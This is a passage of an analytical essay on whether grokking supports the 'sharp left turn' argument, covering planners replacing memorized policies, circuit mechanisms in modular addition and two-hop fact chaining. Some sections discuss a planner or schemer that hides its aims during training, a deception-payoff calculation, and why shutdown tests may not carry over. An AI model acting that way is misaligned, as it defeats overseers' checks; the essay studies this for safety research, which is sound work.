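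Training won't always favor a planner. *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization*, part of the 2019 work that introduced the term, gives tic-tac-toe as a counterexample, since simple rules are enough to play it perfectly. Many tasks probably have a similar option between a full list and a planner, which the post's comparison leaves out. Weight decay also penalizes total weight, which is different from length of description. A search procedure may take three lines to write down, but a network that passes information once through a fixed stack of layers needs separate weights for each step of the search. Language models that write out intermediate steps and read them back can reuse the same weights for each step, which makes a planner more plausible for them than for the network in the post.

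Of the argument's claims, grokking best supports the one that a planner takes over where it agrees with the policy. In grokking, two circuits give the same outputs on the training cases, and the weight penalty determines which one survives. But grokking experiments use fixed training data, whereas a system that learns from rewards usually affects which situations it meets next, so its data shifts as it changes. Such a system may never reach the long period in which it already gets everything right and only the penalty still changes the weights.

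orthonormal then argues that a stronger planner, which matches the policy in more situations, gains control of more of them. This follows from the same arithmetic, but only until the planner handles every situation that occurs in training. After that, there are no stored actions left to delete, and the penalty no longer favors a better planner.

To get beyond that ceiling, the post relies on a capability overhang, meaning that the first planner would be far better than its job requires. Orthonormal draws the evidence from human history, describing humans as nearly the dumbest species that could build on its own culture, yet smart enough to master tasks our ancestors never evolved to face. The first planner in an AI might likewise use the same computing resources much better than the circuits around it. It would then have spare capacity to notice what training selects for and to behave accordingly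 until its circumstances changed. Orthonormal concedes that a planner with only a tiny advantage, or with rival planners, would have little room for this.

I find the claim about spare capacity the weakest part of the argument, and it is the part that makes the planner dangerous. Nothing in the experiments on division or addition corresponds to this capacity. The only support for it is human evolution, which Soares also uses, so grokking gives a reader who doubts his reading of that case no independent reason to believe in the spare capacity.

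### The reply in the comments

The main objection in the comments on the post comes from LawrenceC, apparently Lawrence Chan, another of Nanda's co-authors. He thinks the grokking work doesn't provide a mechanism for planners to emerge, because the setups that produce grokking differ materially from those used to train large language models. He takes the work as a hint of something more basic, that simple solutions that generalize often exist among the possible settings of a network's weights but don't work until many components line up. In his view, weight decay and some less explicit pressures favour these solutions once there is enough data.

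A grokking network keeps training on the same few thousand examples long after it has memorized them all, whereas a language model sees most of its training text only once or a few times. Weight decay in a language model therefore has no complete set of memorized answers to remove.

Orthonormal's post gives a partial answer, based on a speculation by Nanda and his co-author Tom Lieberum. They suggested that grokking is hard to notice in large models because it happens all the time, and that a smooth loss curve is the sum of many small, abrupt gains. Orthonormal uses this against the suggestion that developers could simply stop training before a system groks anything, and regards a planner that arises during the initial fall in loss as the especially dangerous case. But a gain made before the network has fitted its data isn't grokking in the narrow sense, and the planner would have no finished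 policy to replace. Orthonormal also says that bigger models and more data make grokking stronger and faster. They do make it faster, but Power and colleagues found that more data largely removes the delay that defines grokking.

Another commenter cites a paper on grokking that sorts patterns into three kinds. Patterns such as rules of thumb are quick to learn and generalize well, memorized answers take a little longer and generalize badly, and full rules are slow to learn and generalize well. A table of arbitrary symbols has almost no useful rules of thumb, so a network that trains on a small part of it stays near chance until it has learned the full rule. Most real tasks have many. A planner or learning procedure in a large system would probably replace heuristics that already work fairly well on new cases, and Krakovna and colleagues do write about replacing heuristics. The gain could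 then be much less dramatic than the jump on a division table.

LawrenceC's objection doesn't rule out grokking as a laboratory model, since every laboratory setup differs from what it models. But repeated data and weight decay usually drive the switch in small networks, so a defender of the model has to name something in large-scale training that would have the same effect. Steinhardt suggests one candidate, which is that a new heuristic displaces an old one when it predicts better. His example of a switch inside a model is the final stage of Nanda's addition run, in which the network removes what remains of its memorized answers.

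If better prediction drives the switch, though, the model's answers on the training data improve, and developers could in principle see that happen. Steinhardt also describes how a planner could arise without a memorized policy. People write most text with some plan in mind, and stories follow characters who pursue goals, so a model that can represent plans will predict text better. He also cites preliminary evidence from other researchers' experiments that the language models of the time could do some basic planning. That makes planners more likely and grokking less relevant to how they arise.

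### What follows for safety checks

The position has a practical consequence that holds despite most of these objections. Suppose that developers test a system in 500 situations in January, find that it accepts being switched off in all of them, and keep training it until June. If the same mechanism still produces its behaviour, the January result is good evidence about June. If a new mechanism has replaced the old one, the result still carries over to situations that the training covers, because training keeps the two mechanisms in agreement there, but it is very weak evidence about other situations.

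Running the test again in June helps less if the 500 situations resemble the training data, because the old and new mechanisms would both pass, just as a network gets its training equations right before and after it groks. Grokking researchers avoid this problem by testing on held-out cells of a table they know completely. Developers can hold out situations too, but they can't sample situations that will arise only once the system is much more capable.

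The problem could be worse if a system has aims of its own. An AI safety textbook from CeSIA, a French centre for AI safety, illustrates this with a story about a child who has to hire adults to run a company. Some candidates are honest, some only want to please, and some plan to take the company's wealth once they are in charge. The textbook describes the schemers as "behaviorally indistinguishable" from the honest candidates during training. Grokking supports the more general point that identical answers can come from different mechanisms, but it is not evidence that a system will scheme.

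Steinhardt uses a calculation to show how a check can go wrong even without a new mechanism. Suppose human raters score a system's outputs from 1 to 7, giving 6 to a good honest answer, 6.5 to a deceptive answer they don't catch, and 1 to one they do. If the chance of getting away with deception is p, deception scores higher on average when 6.5p + 1(1 − p) > 6, or when p is above about 91%. A system would therefore go from never deceiving to always deceiving as its chance of success rose from 90% to 92%. He notes that the real change would be smoother because the chance of success varies from case to case. Still, a steadily growing ability could produce a behaviour that appears rather suddenly, so a sudden change in behaviour doesn't show that the mechanism has changed.

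### What the position needs

The change of mechanism makes grokking a good model of the capability side only if three things are true of the larger system.

- The new mechanism replaces the old one. If it only extends it, the old mechanism goes on handling the cases it handled before, and earlier tests stay informative about those. Even in small networks the replacement may be partial, since the networks that Power and colleagues trained on some wrong equations kept the wrong answers and learned the rule as well.
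- The change is fast compared with the time between tests. Otherwise, developers can examine versions of the system from partway through. Nanda and colleagues found that their network made continuous progress towards the rule, although its test scores rose late.
- The new mechanism has wider reach than the old one, wide enough to include domains that the training did not cover.

The critic's objection returns if wider reach is required, because a system could replace its mechanism completely overnight and still do exactly the same tasks. That would be a problem for anyone who relied on old tests, but it would not mean the system's capabilities generalize far.

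Orthonormal's own illustration of grokking also stays within one domain. The post describes an AI that trains on the night skies of ten thousand star systems. At first it recognizes each system and replays what it has memorized. Later it finds a circuit for epicycles, the circles upon circles of ancient astronomy, and then one for Kepler's laws of planetary motion. After that it can predict the sky of a star system it has never seen. This goes further than a grokked network can on a table of arbitrary symbols, because the new star system was never part of the training. It is still only about level 2 of the five levels, because the AI's better method for astronomy doesn't make it any better at chemistry.

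A planner doesn't necessarily work in more domains than a list of actions does. Steinhardt's examples of systems that choose actions by their long-term consequences include AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, and he classes it as narrow because it can only place stones on a Go board. A planner works in new domains only if it also understands them, and replacing a list of actions with a planner doesn't supply that understanding.

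The case is strongest if it rests on meta-learning, because a general learning procedure would let a system generalize across domains. A network that learns a rule for addition can fill in unseen cells of its table. Similarly, a system that acquires a learning procedure by training on many tasks can presumably handle unseen tasks, but this has only been shown for tasks like the ones it trained on. If all of them were modular arithmetic, there is no reason to expect the procedure to work on biology. If they came from most of what people have written, the range might be wide enough. To find out, researchers would have to train a network on many tasks, see whether a general procedure replaces the separate solutions, and then test it on tasks of a different kind, which they can't do with a run on one table.

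## Does grokking replace one mechanism with another, and how suddenly?

A grokking network is small enough for researchers to examine its internal workings and check whether a new mechanism replaces the old one, and how quickly. For modular addition, they have good evidence that it does, but how quickly depends a great deal on what they measure.

### How the network adds

The circuit that Nanda and colleagues found places numbers on a circle and adds them by adding their angles. For modulus p, the number a sits at an angle of 2πka/p, where 2π is a full turn. The whole number k, called the frequency, is how many times the numbers from 0 to p − 1 wind around the circle. The network stores each position as the cosine and sine of its angle, then adds in three steps.

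1. For each of a few frequencies, the network looks up the cosine and sine of a's angle and of b's angle. This is easy because every symbol has its own vector of weights.
2. The middle layers multiply these values to get the cosine and sine of the two angles added together. They use two identities from school trigonometry: cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y, and sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y.
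3. The last layers give every possible answer c a score, which is roughly the sum of cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p) over the chosen frequencies. A cosine has its highest value, 1, when the angle is a whole number of turns, and for the right answer this is true at every frequency.

3 + 5 modulo 7 is 1, because 8 wraps around to 1. At frequency 1, each unit is a seventh of a turn, or about 51.4 degrees. That puts 3 at 154.3 degrees (cosine −0.901, sine 0.434) and 5 at 257.1 degrees (cosine −0.223, sine −0.975). The first identity gives (−0.901 × −0.223) − (0.434 × −0.975), or about 0.62. The second gives (0.434 × −0.223) + (−0.901 × −0.975), or about 0.78. Those are the cosine and sine of 51.4 degrees, the position of 1. The network needs no separate step to subtract 7, since eight sevenths of a turn ends at the same point as one seventh.

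With frequencies 1 and 2, the seven possible answers get these scores:

| Answer c | Frequency 1 | Frequency 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 2 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| 3 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 4 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |
| 6 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |

Frequency 1 alone already picks the right answer, but only by 0.38 over its neighbours. Adding frequency 2 widens the lead to 1.60.

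With 113 numbers, a single frequency is much less useful. Nanda and colleagues' network learned to use five of the 56 possible frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. At frequency 14, an answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998, almost as high as the right answer. At frequency 35, the same wrong answer scores −0.990, so adding the scores across frequencies separates it from the right answer.

To check that the network works this way, they compared its scores with the formula in step 3, using a separate multiplier for each frequency. The formula accounted for 95% of the variation in the scores across all pairs and all answers. When they replaced the network's scores with the formula's, the held-out loss fell by about four fifths, so most of what the formula left out was noise. Four more networks that started from different random weights learned the same method but used other frequencies, three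 or four each.

### What happens during the flat stretch

Once Nanda and colleagues understood the finished circuit, they went back and measured how much of it existed at each point in training. They used two progress measures, which are quantities that change smoothly before a sudden change in behaviour.

- Restricted loss is the network's loss when only the part of its output that comes from the five key frequencies is kept. It is low if the circuit already works.
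- Excluded loss is the loss on the training examples when those frequencies are removed and everything else stays. It is low if the network can still get its training answers without the circuit. Memorized answers should be spread thinly over all the frequencies, so removing a few should barely affect them.

These measures divide the run into three phases:

| Phase | Epochs | Held-out loss | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
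|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorization | 0 to 1,400 | High | High | Falls |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | Flat | Starts to fall | Rises |
| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | Drops suddenly | Keeps falling | Levels off |

The rise in excluded loss during circuit formation is the best evidence for replacement. The ordinary training loss was flat during those 8,000 epochs, but the network gradually lost its ability to produce the training answers without the key frequencies, so the same correct answers were coming to depend on a different mechanism. The sum of the squared weights fell at the same time, which suggests that weight decay drove the change.

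Performance on unseen pairs jumped only in the cleanup phase, after the generalizing circuit had formed. A working circuit can go so long without producing right answers because the memorizing circuit also scores unseen pairs, and its scores are wrong. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) shows this effect with a simplified model. In the model, the generalizing circuit adds g to the right answer's score on every pair. The memorizing circuit adds m to the right answer's score on training pairs and to some wrong answer's score on the others. With 113 possible answers, the network gives the right answer on an unseen pair with probability e^g / (e^g + e^m + 111).

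Suppose, with invented numbers, that g rises from 6 to 8 while m falls from 8 to 6. On training pairs the total stays at 14, and the network is more than 99.9% confident in the right answer throughout. On unseen pairs the probability of the right answer rises from about 12% to 85%, and the network's top choice changes from wrong to right as soon as g exceeds m. If this happens at about the same time for most unseen pairs, accuracy jumps even though both circuits have changed smoothly.

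Saving a copy of Nanda and colleagues' network every 1,000 epochs would have given about eight readings of the restricted loss during circuit formation, before the held-out loss moved. Those readings could only have been taken after training, because choosing the frequencies to keep requires the finished network. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, describes grokking as the setting where researchers have demonstrated this kind of measure most completely, but notes that they typically derive the measure from the finished mechanism and then apply it to earlier versions of the network. Nanda and colleagues mention a version that tries all 56 frequencies and keeps the largest effect, but this still requires knowing that the circuit uses frequencies. They also have no threshold that would predict when the jump will come.

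### Why the rule wins

Both circuits get every training pair right, so training accuracy doesn't favor either one. Varma and colleagues argue that the deciding factor is efficiency, meaning how large a score a circuit produces for a given total weight. Even at perfect accuracy, larger scores keep lowering the loss slightly because they raise the probability given to the right answers, while weight decay pushes all the weights down. The circuit that gets more score from the same weight grows stronger while the other weakens.

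The generalizing circuit's greater efficiency explains why the network switches to it, but the delay before the switch also requires that circuit to be slower to learn. Varma and colleagues simulated a generalizing circuit that was both more efficient and slower to learn than the memorizing one, and the held-out loss fell late, as in grokking. The loss never fell when they made the generalizing circuit the less efficient of the two, and there was no delay when both circuits learned at the same speed.

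Memorizing becomes less efficient as the training set grows, because each new pair needs another stored answer, whereas a rule for addition is as efficient for 10,000 pairs as for 1,000. Memorizing should therefore be more efficient than the rule on a small enough training set, and less efficient past some critical data size. A network should grok only past that size.

Varma and colleagues prove a formula for the relative strength of two circuits that give identical scores on the training data. Let P be the weight a circuit needs to produce a score of standard size, measured as the square root of the sum of its squared weights. Let κ describe how fast its output grows with its weights, so that doubling the weights multiplies the output by 2^κ. If κ is below 2, the loss is lowest when each circuit's strength is proportional to P^(−2κ/(2 − κ)). Their simulation sets κ to 1.2, which makes the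 exponent −3, and gives the generalizing circuit a P of 1 and the memorizing circuit a P of 2. The generalizing circuit therefore ends up eight times as strong, with 89% of the total strength.

Suppose the rule needs a weight norm of 1 regardless of the amount of data, and each memorized answer adds the same amount to the sum of squared weights. The norm needed to memorize D pairs then grows with the square root of D. We can set it to √(D/1,000), an invented scale that makes the two norms equal at a critical data size of 1,000 pairs.

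| Training pairs | Cost of memorizing | Cost of the rule | Rule's share of the strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 0.50 | 1 | 11% |
| 500 | 0.71 | 1 | 26% |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 1 | 50% |
| 2,000 | 1.41 | 1 | 74% |
| 4,000 | 2.00 | 1 | 89% |

The share changes smoothly, but the stronger circuit determines the answer to an unseen pair. So in this example, accuracy on unseen pairs would go from almost zero just below 1,000 training pairs to almost perfect just above.

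In the theorem's second case, where κ is 2 or more, the more efficient circuit gets all the strength and the other disappears. So on this theory, the old mechanism can either disappear completely or survive in a weaker form.

Varma and colleagues also measured how much weight real networks needed to reach a given score. They trained some networks on random answers, which no rule can predict, so those networks could only memorize. They trained others on large parts of the table and checked that more than 95% of the output came from the trigonometric circuit, which uses the rule. As the data grew, memorizing needed more weight for the same score, but the rule did not. The weight needed varied a lot between random starts, though, and some memorizing circuits needed less than the rule.

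Their explanation relies on weight decay, and they admit that it is incomplete because networks sometimes grok without weight decay. They suspect that another effect of training favours the more efficient circuit in those cases.

### Switching back, and stopping halfway

If the amount of training data determines which circuit the network uses, removing data should reverse the switch. Varma and colleagues trained networks on the whole 113 × 113 table until they were 100% accurate, then continued training on a small part of it. When that part was small enough, accuracy on the rest of the table fell to almost zero, while accuracy on the remaining training pairs stayed at 100%, even though those pairs still followed the rule. They call this ungrokking. The data size at which accuracy collapsed was the same for different strengths of weight decay, as the theory predicts. They also saw ungrokking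 on many other arithmetic and rearrangement tasks.

Near the critical size, the two circuits should be about equally strong. Varma and colleagues trained 200 networks, each on 1,500 to 2,050 pairs. At least six ended with middling accuracy on unseen pairs, including one at 83%, which they call semi-grokking. Many others stayed at middling accuracy for a long time before they generalized fully. One that trained on 1,532 pairs reached about 55% after 8 million epochs, stayed there for another 10 million, and then rose to 100%. Varma and colleagues think it may have found a more efficient version of the rule.

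Accuracy also depends on where the network starts. Grokked networks that continued training on only 800 to 1,000 pairs still had about 70% accuracy, while a new network that reached about 70% had trained on around 2,000. Varma and colleagues conclude that a single critical data size is an oversimplification. A network can apparently keep a rule on less data than it needs to learn it.

They don't discuss the sharp left turn, but their results weaken the analogy. Soares pictures competence as a well that systems slide into, which suggests that they stay there. A grokked network keeps its rule only as long as its training data make the rule the more efficient option, so grokking is a worse model of a point of no return. This is probably little comfort to developers, because a large system's data are unlikely to shrink below some critical amount by accident, and shrinking them deliberately would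 destroy the abilities developers had trained it to have.

Semi-grokking shows that one mechanism can replace another only partially. In a system that has partly changed, a safety check based on the old mechanism might work for some inputs and fail for others, which could be harder to deal with than a complete switch. But developers could also examine this intermediate state, which lasted 10 million epochs in one network. Such states are rare in modular addition, and the researchers had to choose the data sizes carefully to find them.

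Gradual transitions may be more common in realistic settings. Varma and colleagues say that the sharp jump in arithmetic depends on having only two groups of circuits, one that memorizes quickly but inefficiently and one that generalizes slowly but efficiently, with nothing in between. They expect a task like predicting text to involve many circuits, for spelling, grammar, arithmetic and so on, with a wide range of learning speeds and efficiencies. Some circuits could then replace others throughout training without any one jump standing out.

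Stored answers can also replace a more general method. In-context learning is when a model works out a new task from examples in its prompt, with no change to its weights. Singh and others found that transformers can acquire this ability and later replace it with answers stored in their weights, unless training includes weight decay. Varma and colleagues suspect that efficiency explains this too. The finding matters here because the best candidate for a grokking-like route to a sharp left turn is a learning procedure that takes over from stored answers.

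### Slow representations and a hasty last layer

Restricted and excluded loss work only for tasks whose circuits researchers have already worked out. *Two Speeds of Learning* (Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues, 2026) uses measures that don't require this knowledge. It divides a network into an encoder, which is everything before the last layer, and a readout, which is the last layer. The encoder turns each input into a list of numbers, called the representation, and the readout turns the representation into scores for the possible answers.

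Their main measure of the encoder is its critical dimension. When the representations are projected onto a randomly chosen space with fewer dimensions, this is roughly the smallest number of dimensions at which flat boundaries can still separate them by correct answer at least half the time. A low value means the groups of representations for different answers are well separated, so even a poorly chosen readout has a good chance of telling them apart.

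Chou and colleagues use it to test a popular account of grokking in which the network's internal features start to reorganize only when grokking begins, much as in the two-phase explanation from Mohamadi and colleagues. On a strict reading of this account, the critical dimension should stay level and then drop at the jump.

In their experiments, the critical dimension fell from early in training. They tested modular addition, the rearrangements of five objects, and a task in which the answer depends on three unidentified entries in a list of 40. Depending on the task and network, 20% to 80% of the total fall on training examples came before held-out accuracy began to rise, as did 5% to 50% of the fall on held-out examples. The strict account is therefore nearly right for some of these networks, those near the 5% end.

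The readout, in contrast, was changing before grokking in directions that suited the training examples much better than the held-out ones. This gap was typically largest after training accuracy reached 100% and before held-out accuracy began to rise, and it shrank as the networks generalized. It was much smaller in comparison networks that did not grok. Chou and colleagues conclude that grokking occurs because the representation improves slowly and steadily, while the readout changes faster and overfits until the representation catches up.

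This fits the three phases quite well. A growing circuit should show up as a better representation, and the removal of memorized answers should show up as a readout that no longer favours the training examples. But this doesn't show that only the last layer switches. Chou and colleagues split the network at one place and leave the intermediate layers to later work. Nanda and colleagues also saw the cleanup in the input weights, which became concentrated on a few frequencies as the held-out loss dropped.

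Chou and colleagues also re-examined the experiment in which Liu and colleagues had induced grokking on images of handwritten digits. That experiment multiplies the starting weights by more than four and trains on only 1,000 of the 60,000 training images. Accuracy on test images eventually rises, but only to about 80%, whereas a much older method reaches nearly 98% on the same task. The representation got worse during the delay: when Chou and colleagues fitted a new readout to the encoder at successive points in training, its accuracy fell. With ordinary starting weights and all the images, the delay disappeared. The network's accuracy curve looks like grokking, but there is no sign that a better mechanism was forming during the delay. A late rise in held-out accuracy is therefore not enough to show that one mechanism has replaced another.

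### How much of the delay the experimenter chooses

Quintin Pope, who also criticizes Soares's argument from evolution, was excited when he first read about grokking but now thinks it is probably an unimportant side effect of how people train these networks. He reports that he could avoid grokking on modular arithmetic altogether by leaving out weight decay, training on all the data at every step, using a low learning rate (the size of each change to the weights), and computing the loss at high numerical precision.

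He told a commenter that his network had not generalized at all, rather than generalizing without delay. It had only memorized its training data when he stopped after 30,000 steps. It did generalize within that time when he trained on batches of 50 examples or raised the learning rate. His experiment supports the view that a network needs some pressure to leave a memorized solution, which could be weight decay or just noise from small batches. Nanda and colleagues similarly found that without weight decay, their network's excluded loss did not rise, so the generalizing circuit apparently never formed.

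Pope's stronger point is that the delay itself depends on experimenters' choices. Nanda and colleagues varied the set-up of their main experiment and got the following results.

| Set-up | Result |
|---|---|
| 30% to 50% of the table used for training | Learns the rule after a delay |
| 60% or more | Learns the rule immediately |
| 10% or 20% | Does not learn the rule in 40,000 epochs |
| No weight decay | Does not learn the rule |
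| Dropout (randomly switching off neurons) instead of weight decay | Learns the rule after a delay, at two of three settings |
| A penalty on the absolute size of the weights instead | Does not learn the rule |
| Addition modulo 401, with 30% of the table | Learns the rule immediately |

Pope therefore sees grokking as a sign of a mediocre training set-up, in which the network first memorizes and has just enough regularization to correct this later. Companies that train advanced AI will presumably have good set-ups, so he sees little reason to expect results about grokking to apply to their training. This is a serious objection to using grokking as a forecast, but a weaker one to using it as a laboratory model, because the unusual conditions separate fitting the data from learning the rule, which normally happen together.

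He also argues that some grokking is much less sudden than it looks. A well-known plot of grokking has a logarithmic horizontal axis, so steps 100,000 to 1,000,000 take up the same space as steps 1,000 to 10,000. Pope estimates that the rise in that plot takes up between 80% and 95% of all the training steps. The million-step run on division fits his estimate, since its held-out accuracy rose over about 90% of the run. Testing that network every 50,000 steps would have shown it improving over about 18 tests. Pope accepts that grokking can be rapid with weight decay. Even so, the cleanup phase in Nanda and colleagues' run took 4,600 of the first 14,000 epochs, or about a third.

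Learning can still be abrupt without a delay between memorizing and generalizing. Nanda and colleagues trained a network to add five-digit numbers, with newly generated examples at every step. There are 10 billion possible pairs, so the network almost never saw the same one twice and memorizing would not have helped. Its loss was the same on training examples and new ones throughout. Yet the loss on each digit of the answer dropped quickly, at different times for different digits. When they limited the same network to 700 examples, it memorized them first and generalized late.

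They suggest that abruptness comes from circuits whose parts are useful only in combination. For example, suppose a circuit has two parts and its output is the product of their strengths, u × v. Strengthening either part then helps only in proportion to the strength of the other. If u starts at 0 and v at 0.005, as in Varma and colleagues' simulation, and each grows at a rate equal to the other's strength, the output reaches only 0.25% of its target halfway through the time it needs, and 5% after three quarters. Both parts grow from the start, but almost all the visible improvement comes at the end.

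So the delay and the abruptness have different causes and matter differently for the analogy. A circuit made of interdependent parts could form quickly in a system of any size. But when data are plentiful, the training loss drops as the circuit forms, so developers can see that something has changed even if they don't know what. The long delay, when the change is hidden, requires training repeatedly on a limited set of examples, which most training of large language models doesn't do.

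### Replacement and speed

Small networks provide most of the evidence the defender needs to show that one mechanism replaces another. In modular addition with weight decay, the network kept giving the same training answers but came to produce them by a different mechanism, and researchers can shift the balance between the two by changing the amount of data. The main weakness in this evidence is that nobody has worked out how a network memorizes. Varma and colleagues therefore subtract the trigonometric part of the scores, which they attribute to the rule, and count whatever is left as memorization. They warn that this tends to overstate the rule and understate memorization. That bias may partly explain why, in one of their runs, the rule's score for correct training answers had overtaken the memorized score by about step 1,500, but the held-out loss began to fall only around step 3,500.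 The evidence outside arithmetic is thinner, although researchers have also traced a circuit for chaining two facts.

The evidence on speed supports the defender much less. Held-out accuracy can jump, but the circuit behind it grew over thousands of epochs before the jump, and changing the training set-up can make the jump gradual or remove the delay before it. This doesn't show that developers would notice in time. Restricted loss could be measured only in hindsight, because it requires knowledge of the finished circuit. Chou and colleagues' measures don't require that knowledge, so they are more promising as a warning, but their grokking tests used small networks and simple tasks.

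Anyone who argues that the switch is abrupt as well as real also has to explain why a larger system would have nothing useful to learn between memorizing and the full rule. That is nearly true when the task is a table of arbitrary symbols, but it may not be true of a larger system.

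## Does a grokked rule apply to facts it was not trained to combine?

An addition table is a poor test of level 2 generalization, because a network learns about a number only from the sums that contain it. But a network can learn a fact about a person separately, such as that Michelle was born in 1964, and researchers can then ask a question that uses this fact in a combination that never occurred in training.

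The usual test is a two-hop question, such as "Barack's wife was born in?" Answering it takes two facts: Barack's wife is Michelle, and Michelle was born in 1964. Michelle is the bridge entity, which links the two facts but appears in neither the question nor the answer. People who know both facts and have answered such questions about other couples can answer this one without practice. In the experiments below, the network must answer immediately, without first writing down "Michelle."

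### Chaining facts in an invented world

Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, trained a transformer on an invented world of 2,000 entities and 200 relations, all meaningless symbols. Each entity has 20 relations, and each relation leads to a randomly chosen entity, which makes 40,000 single facts. The network learned all 40,000 individually, but the two-hop questions in its training data chained only 38,000 of them, leaving out a reserved 5%.

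The ordinary facts can be combined into roughly 722,000 two-hop questions, and the network trained on 273,600 of them. The rest are a level 1 test, because the network has practised chaining all the facts in them, but in other combinations. The level 2 test has about 2,000 questions, each chaining one reserved fact to another.

After about 14,000 steps, the network got over 99% of its training data right, but its accuracy on unseen ordinary questions had never exceeded 9.2%. After about 50 times as many steps, that accuracy came close to 100%, so the network had grokked. Accuracy on the reserved questions was zero at that point and after 2 million steps. Larger networks learned in fewer steps but showed the same pattern.

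Here the network has learned both facts and a working method for chaining facts, but it can't use the method on these two. This differs from the failure with a missing number in an addition table, where the training data didn't contain the answer.

### Why the second fact is out of reach

A transformer processes its input through a stack of layers, and in the standard design each layer has its own weights. Wang and colleagues' network had eight layers. To find out what each part did, they used the logit lens and causal tracing. The logit lens translates the numbers at an intermediate layer into the network's vocabulary. In causal tracing, they replaced one internal state with a state from a different question and checked whether the answer changed.

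They found a two-stage circuit. The lower layers look up the first fact and produce the bridge entity by about layer 5. The upper layers then combine the bridge entity with the second relation to look up the second fact.

Before the network grokked, the bridge entity was already readable at layer 5, but changing it had little effect on the answer. The network was probably recalling a memorized answer directly from the question. During grokking, the upper layers learned to use the bridge entity, and the answer began to depend heavily on it.

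This circuit eventually replaces memorization because it stores fewer facts. A network that memorizes has to store 40,000 single facts and 273,600 two-hop answers, 313,600 items in all. A network that chains facts needs the 40,000 in its lower layers and a second copy of at most 38,000 of them in its upper layers, about a quarter as many items. Weight decay therefore favours chaining, for the same reason that it favours a rule for addition.

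But training doesn't push the network to store a copy of a reserved fact in its upper layers. Suppose "Michelle was born in 1964" is reserved. The network can answer "Michelle was born in?" from its lower layers. When it processes "Barack's wife was born in?", it identifies Michelle only at layer 5, after the layers that store her birth year have already run, and the upper layers don't contain the year.

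Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, found that on single-fact questions the lower layers find the answer by layer 5, and the upper layers learn only to convert it into output. A linear function predicts what the upper layers do almost perfectly on these questions, but much less well on two-hop questions. Zhang and colleagues then trained just the upper layers on the reserved facts, using the network's own internal representations as input and no two-hop questions. Accuracy improved substantially on questions whose second hop was a reserved fact, which is good evidence that the missing copies were the problem.

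### The position of the reserved fact matters

Wang and colleagues tested only questions in which both facts were reserved. When just one fact is reserved, the result depends on which one it is. Ye, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *How does Transformer Learn Implicit Reasoning?*, found that a standard transformer first memorized its training data, then learned to answer unseen questions about ordinary facts, and much later learned to answer questions in which only the first fact was reserved. It never learned to answer questions in which the second fact was reserved.

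Their explanation is that the network reads a question in order, so its internal state after "Barack" and "wife" is the same whether the question ends there or continues. Training on the single fact therefore shapes the state that the chain starts from. Ye and colleagues measured how similar these states were when different facts led to the same entity. The states from ordinary facts clustered first, and those from reserved facts joined the clusters later, as accuracy rose on questions that start with a reserved fact.

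Ye and colleagues call this success illusory, because it comes from an overlap between the two question formats and doesn't extend to later hops. That seems a little harsh, since the answers are correct, but they have good reason not to call it a general skill. In another run, they never put certain ordinary facts second in a training question. The network failed whenever one of those facts came second, although it could use them in first position.

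The generalizing circuit for two-hop questions is therefore less general than the circuit for addition. It can combine any first fact with any second fact stored in its upper layers, including in new combinations, but those layers learn the second facts one at a time.

### A task where the reserved facts work

Wang and colleagues also trained a network to compare entities, as in "Who is older, A or B?" The data covered 1,000 entities with 20 attributes each, and each attribute had one of 20 ordered values. They left 10% of the facts out of the training comparisons, so the network learned those facts only individually. It grokked this task too, and this time it also answered comparisons of the left-out facts correctly.

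Comparing also takes two facts, but neither depends on the other. The network can look up A's age and B's age at the same time in the lower layers, then compare them in the upper layers, so it needs only one copy of each fact. Reserved facts are stored in the same place as ordinary ones, so the comparison works equally well on them.

In a harder version, the researchers left out the values of the reserved entities and gave the network only some comparisons between reserved and ordinary entities. For example, if A is older than someone aged 40 and younger than someone aged 42, A must be 41. The test questions compared two reserved entities, and the network could answer them only by finding ordinary entities in between. It got 99.3% right, compared with 33.3% for guessing among the three possible answers. It had also worked out most of the missing values, although it was not trained to state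 them.

In both tasks, a network of the same design memorized first and generalized late. The rule it learned extended fully to the reserved facts in one task and not at all in the other. The delayed jump in accuracy looks much the same in both tasks, so it can't determine whether the rule extends to reserved facts.

### Running the same layers twice

If the problem is that the upper layers need facts stored in the lower layers, an obvious remedy is to give both halves of the network the same weights. The network then runs its input through one set of layers and runs the result through those layers again, so the second pass can look up any fact that the first pass can.

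Wang and colleagues tried this by making layers 5 to 8 identical to layers 1 to 4. Their network learned to chain reserved facts, but much more slowly than ordinary ones. Zhang and colleagues did the same and tested all four kinds of question. The counts below follow from the size of the invented world.

| First fact | Second fact | Possible questions | Standard network | Network with shared weights |
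|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Ordinary | About 722,000 | Near 100% | 100% |
| Reserved | Ordinary | About 38,000 | Improves late | 97% |
| Ordinary | Reserved | About 38,000 | Near zero | 97% |
| Reserved | Reserved | About 2,000 | Near zero | 84% |

The benefit was smaller on questions that Zhang and colleagues built from real facts in ordinary language. A network with shared weights got 66% of these questions right when both facts were reserved. With a more modern type of transformer, the figure was 54% on the invented world and 62% on the real facts.

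In *Loop, Think, & Generalize*, Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2026) ran a four-layer block one, two, four or eight times. With one pass, accuracy on reserved facts stayed at zero, as it did for a standard eight-layer transformer. Two passes produced some progress. The networks with shared weights memorized first, then generalized to ordinary questions, and chained reserved facts last, after roughly a hundred times as many epochs as they needed to fit the training data.

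Their other experiment fits the picture of a capability that spreads once a system has found the right method better than any experiment on addition tables does. They trained networks on longer chains, adding questions with one more hop each time accuracy passed 95%. One network needed over 1.3 million steps to master chains of up to four hops, but each further length up to 19 took fewer than about 8,000. Those fifteen extra lengths together took less than a tenth as many steps as the first four hops. Another network, trained on chains of up to 16 hops, could answer questions with as many as 24 if it made more passes than in training. With too many passes, its answers got worse again.

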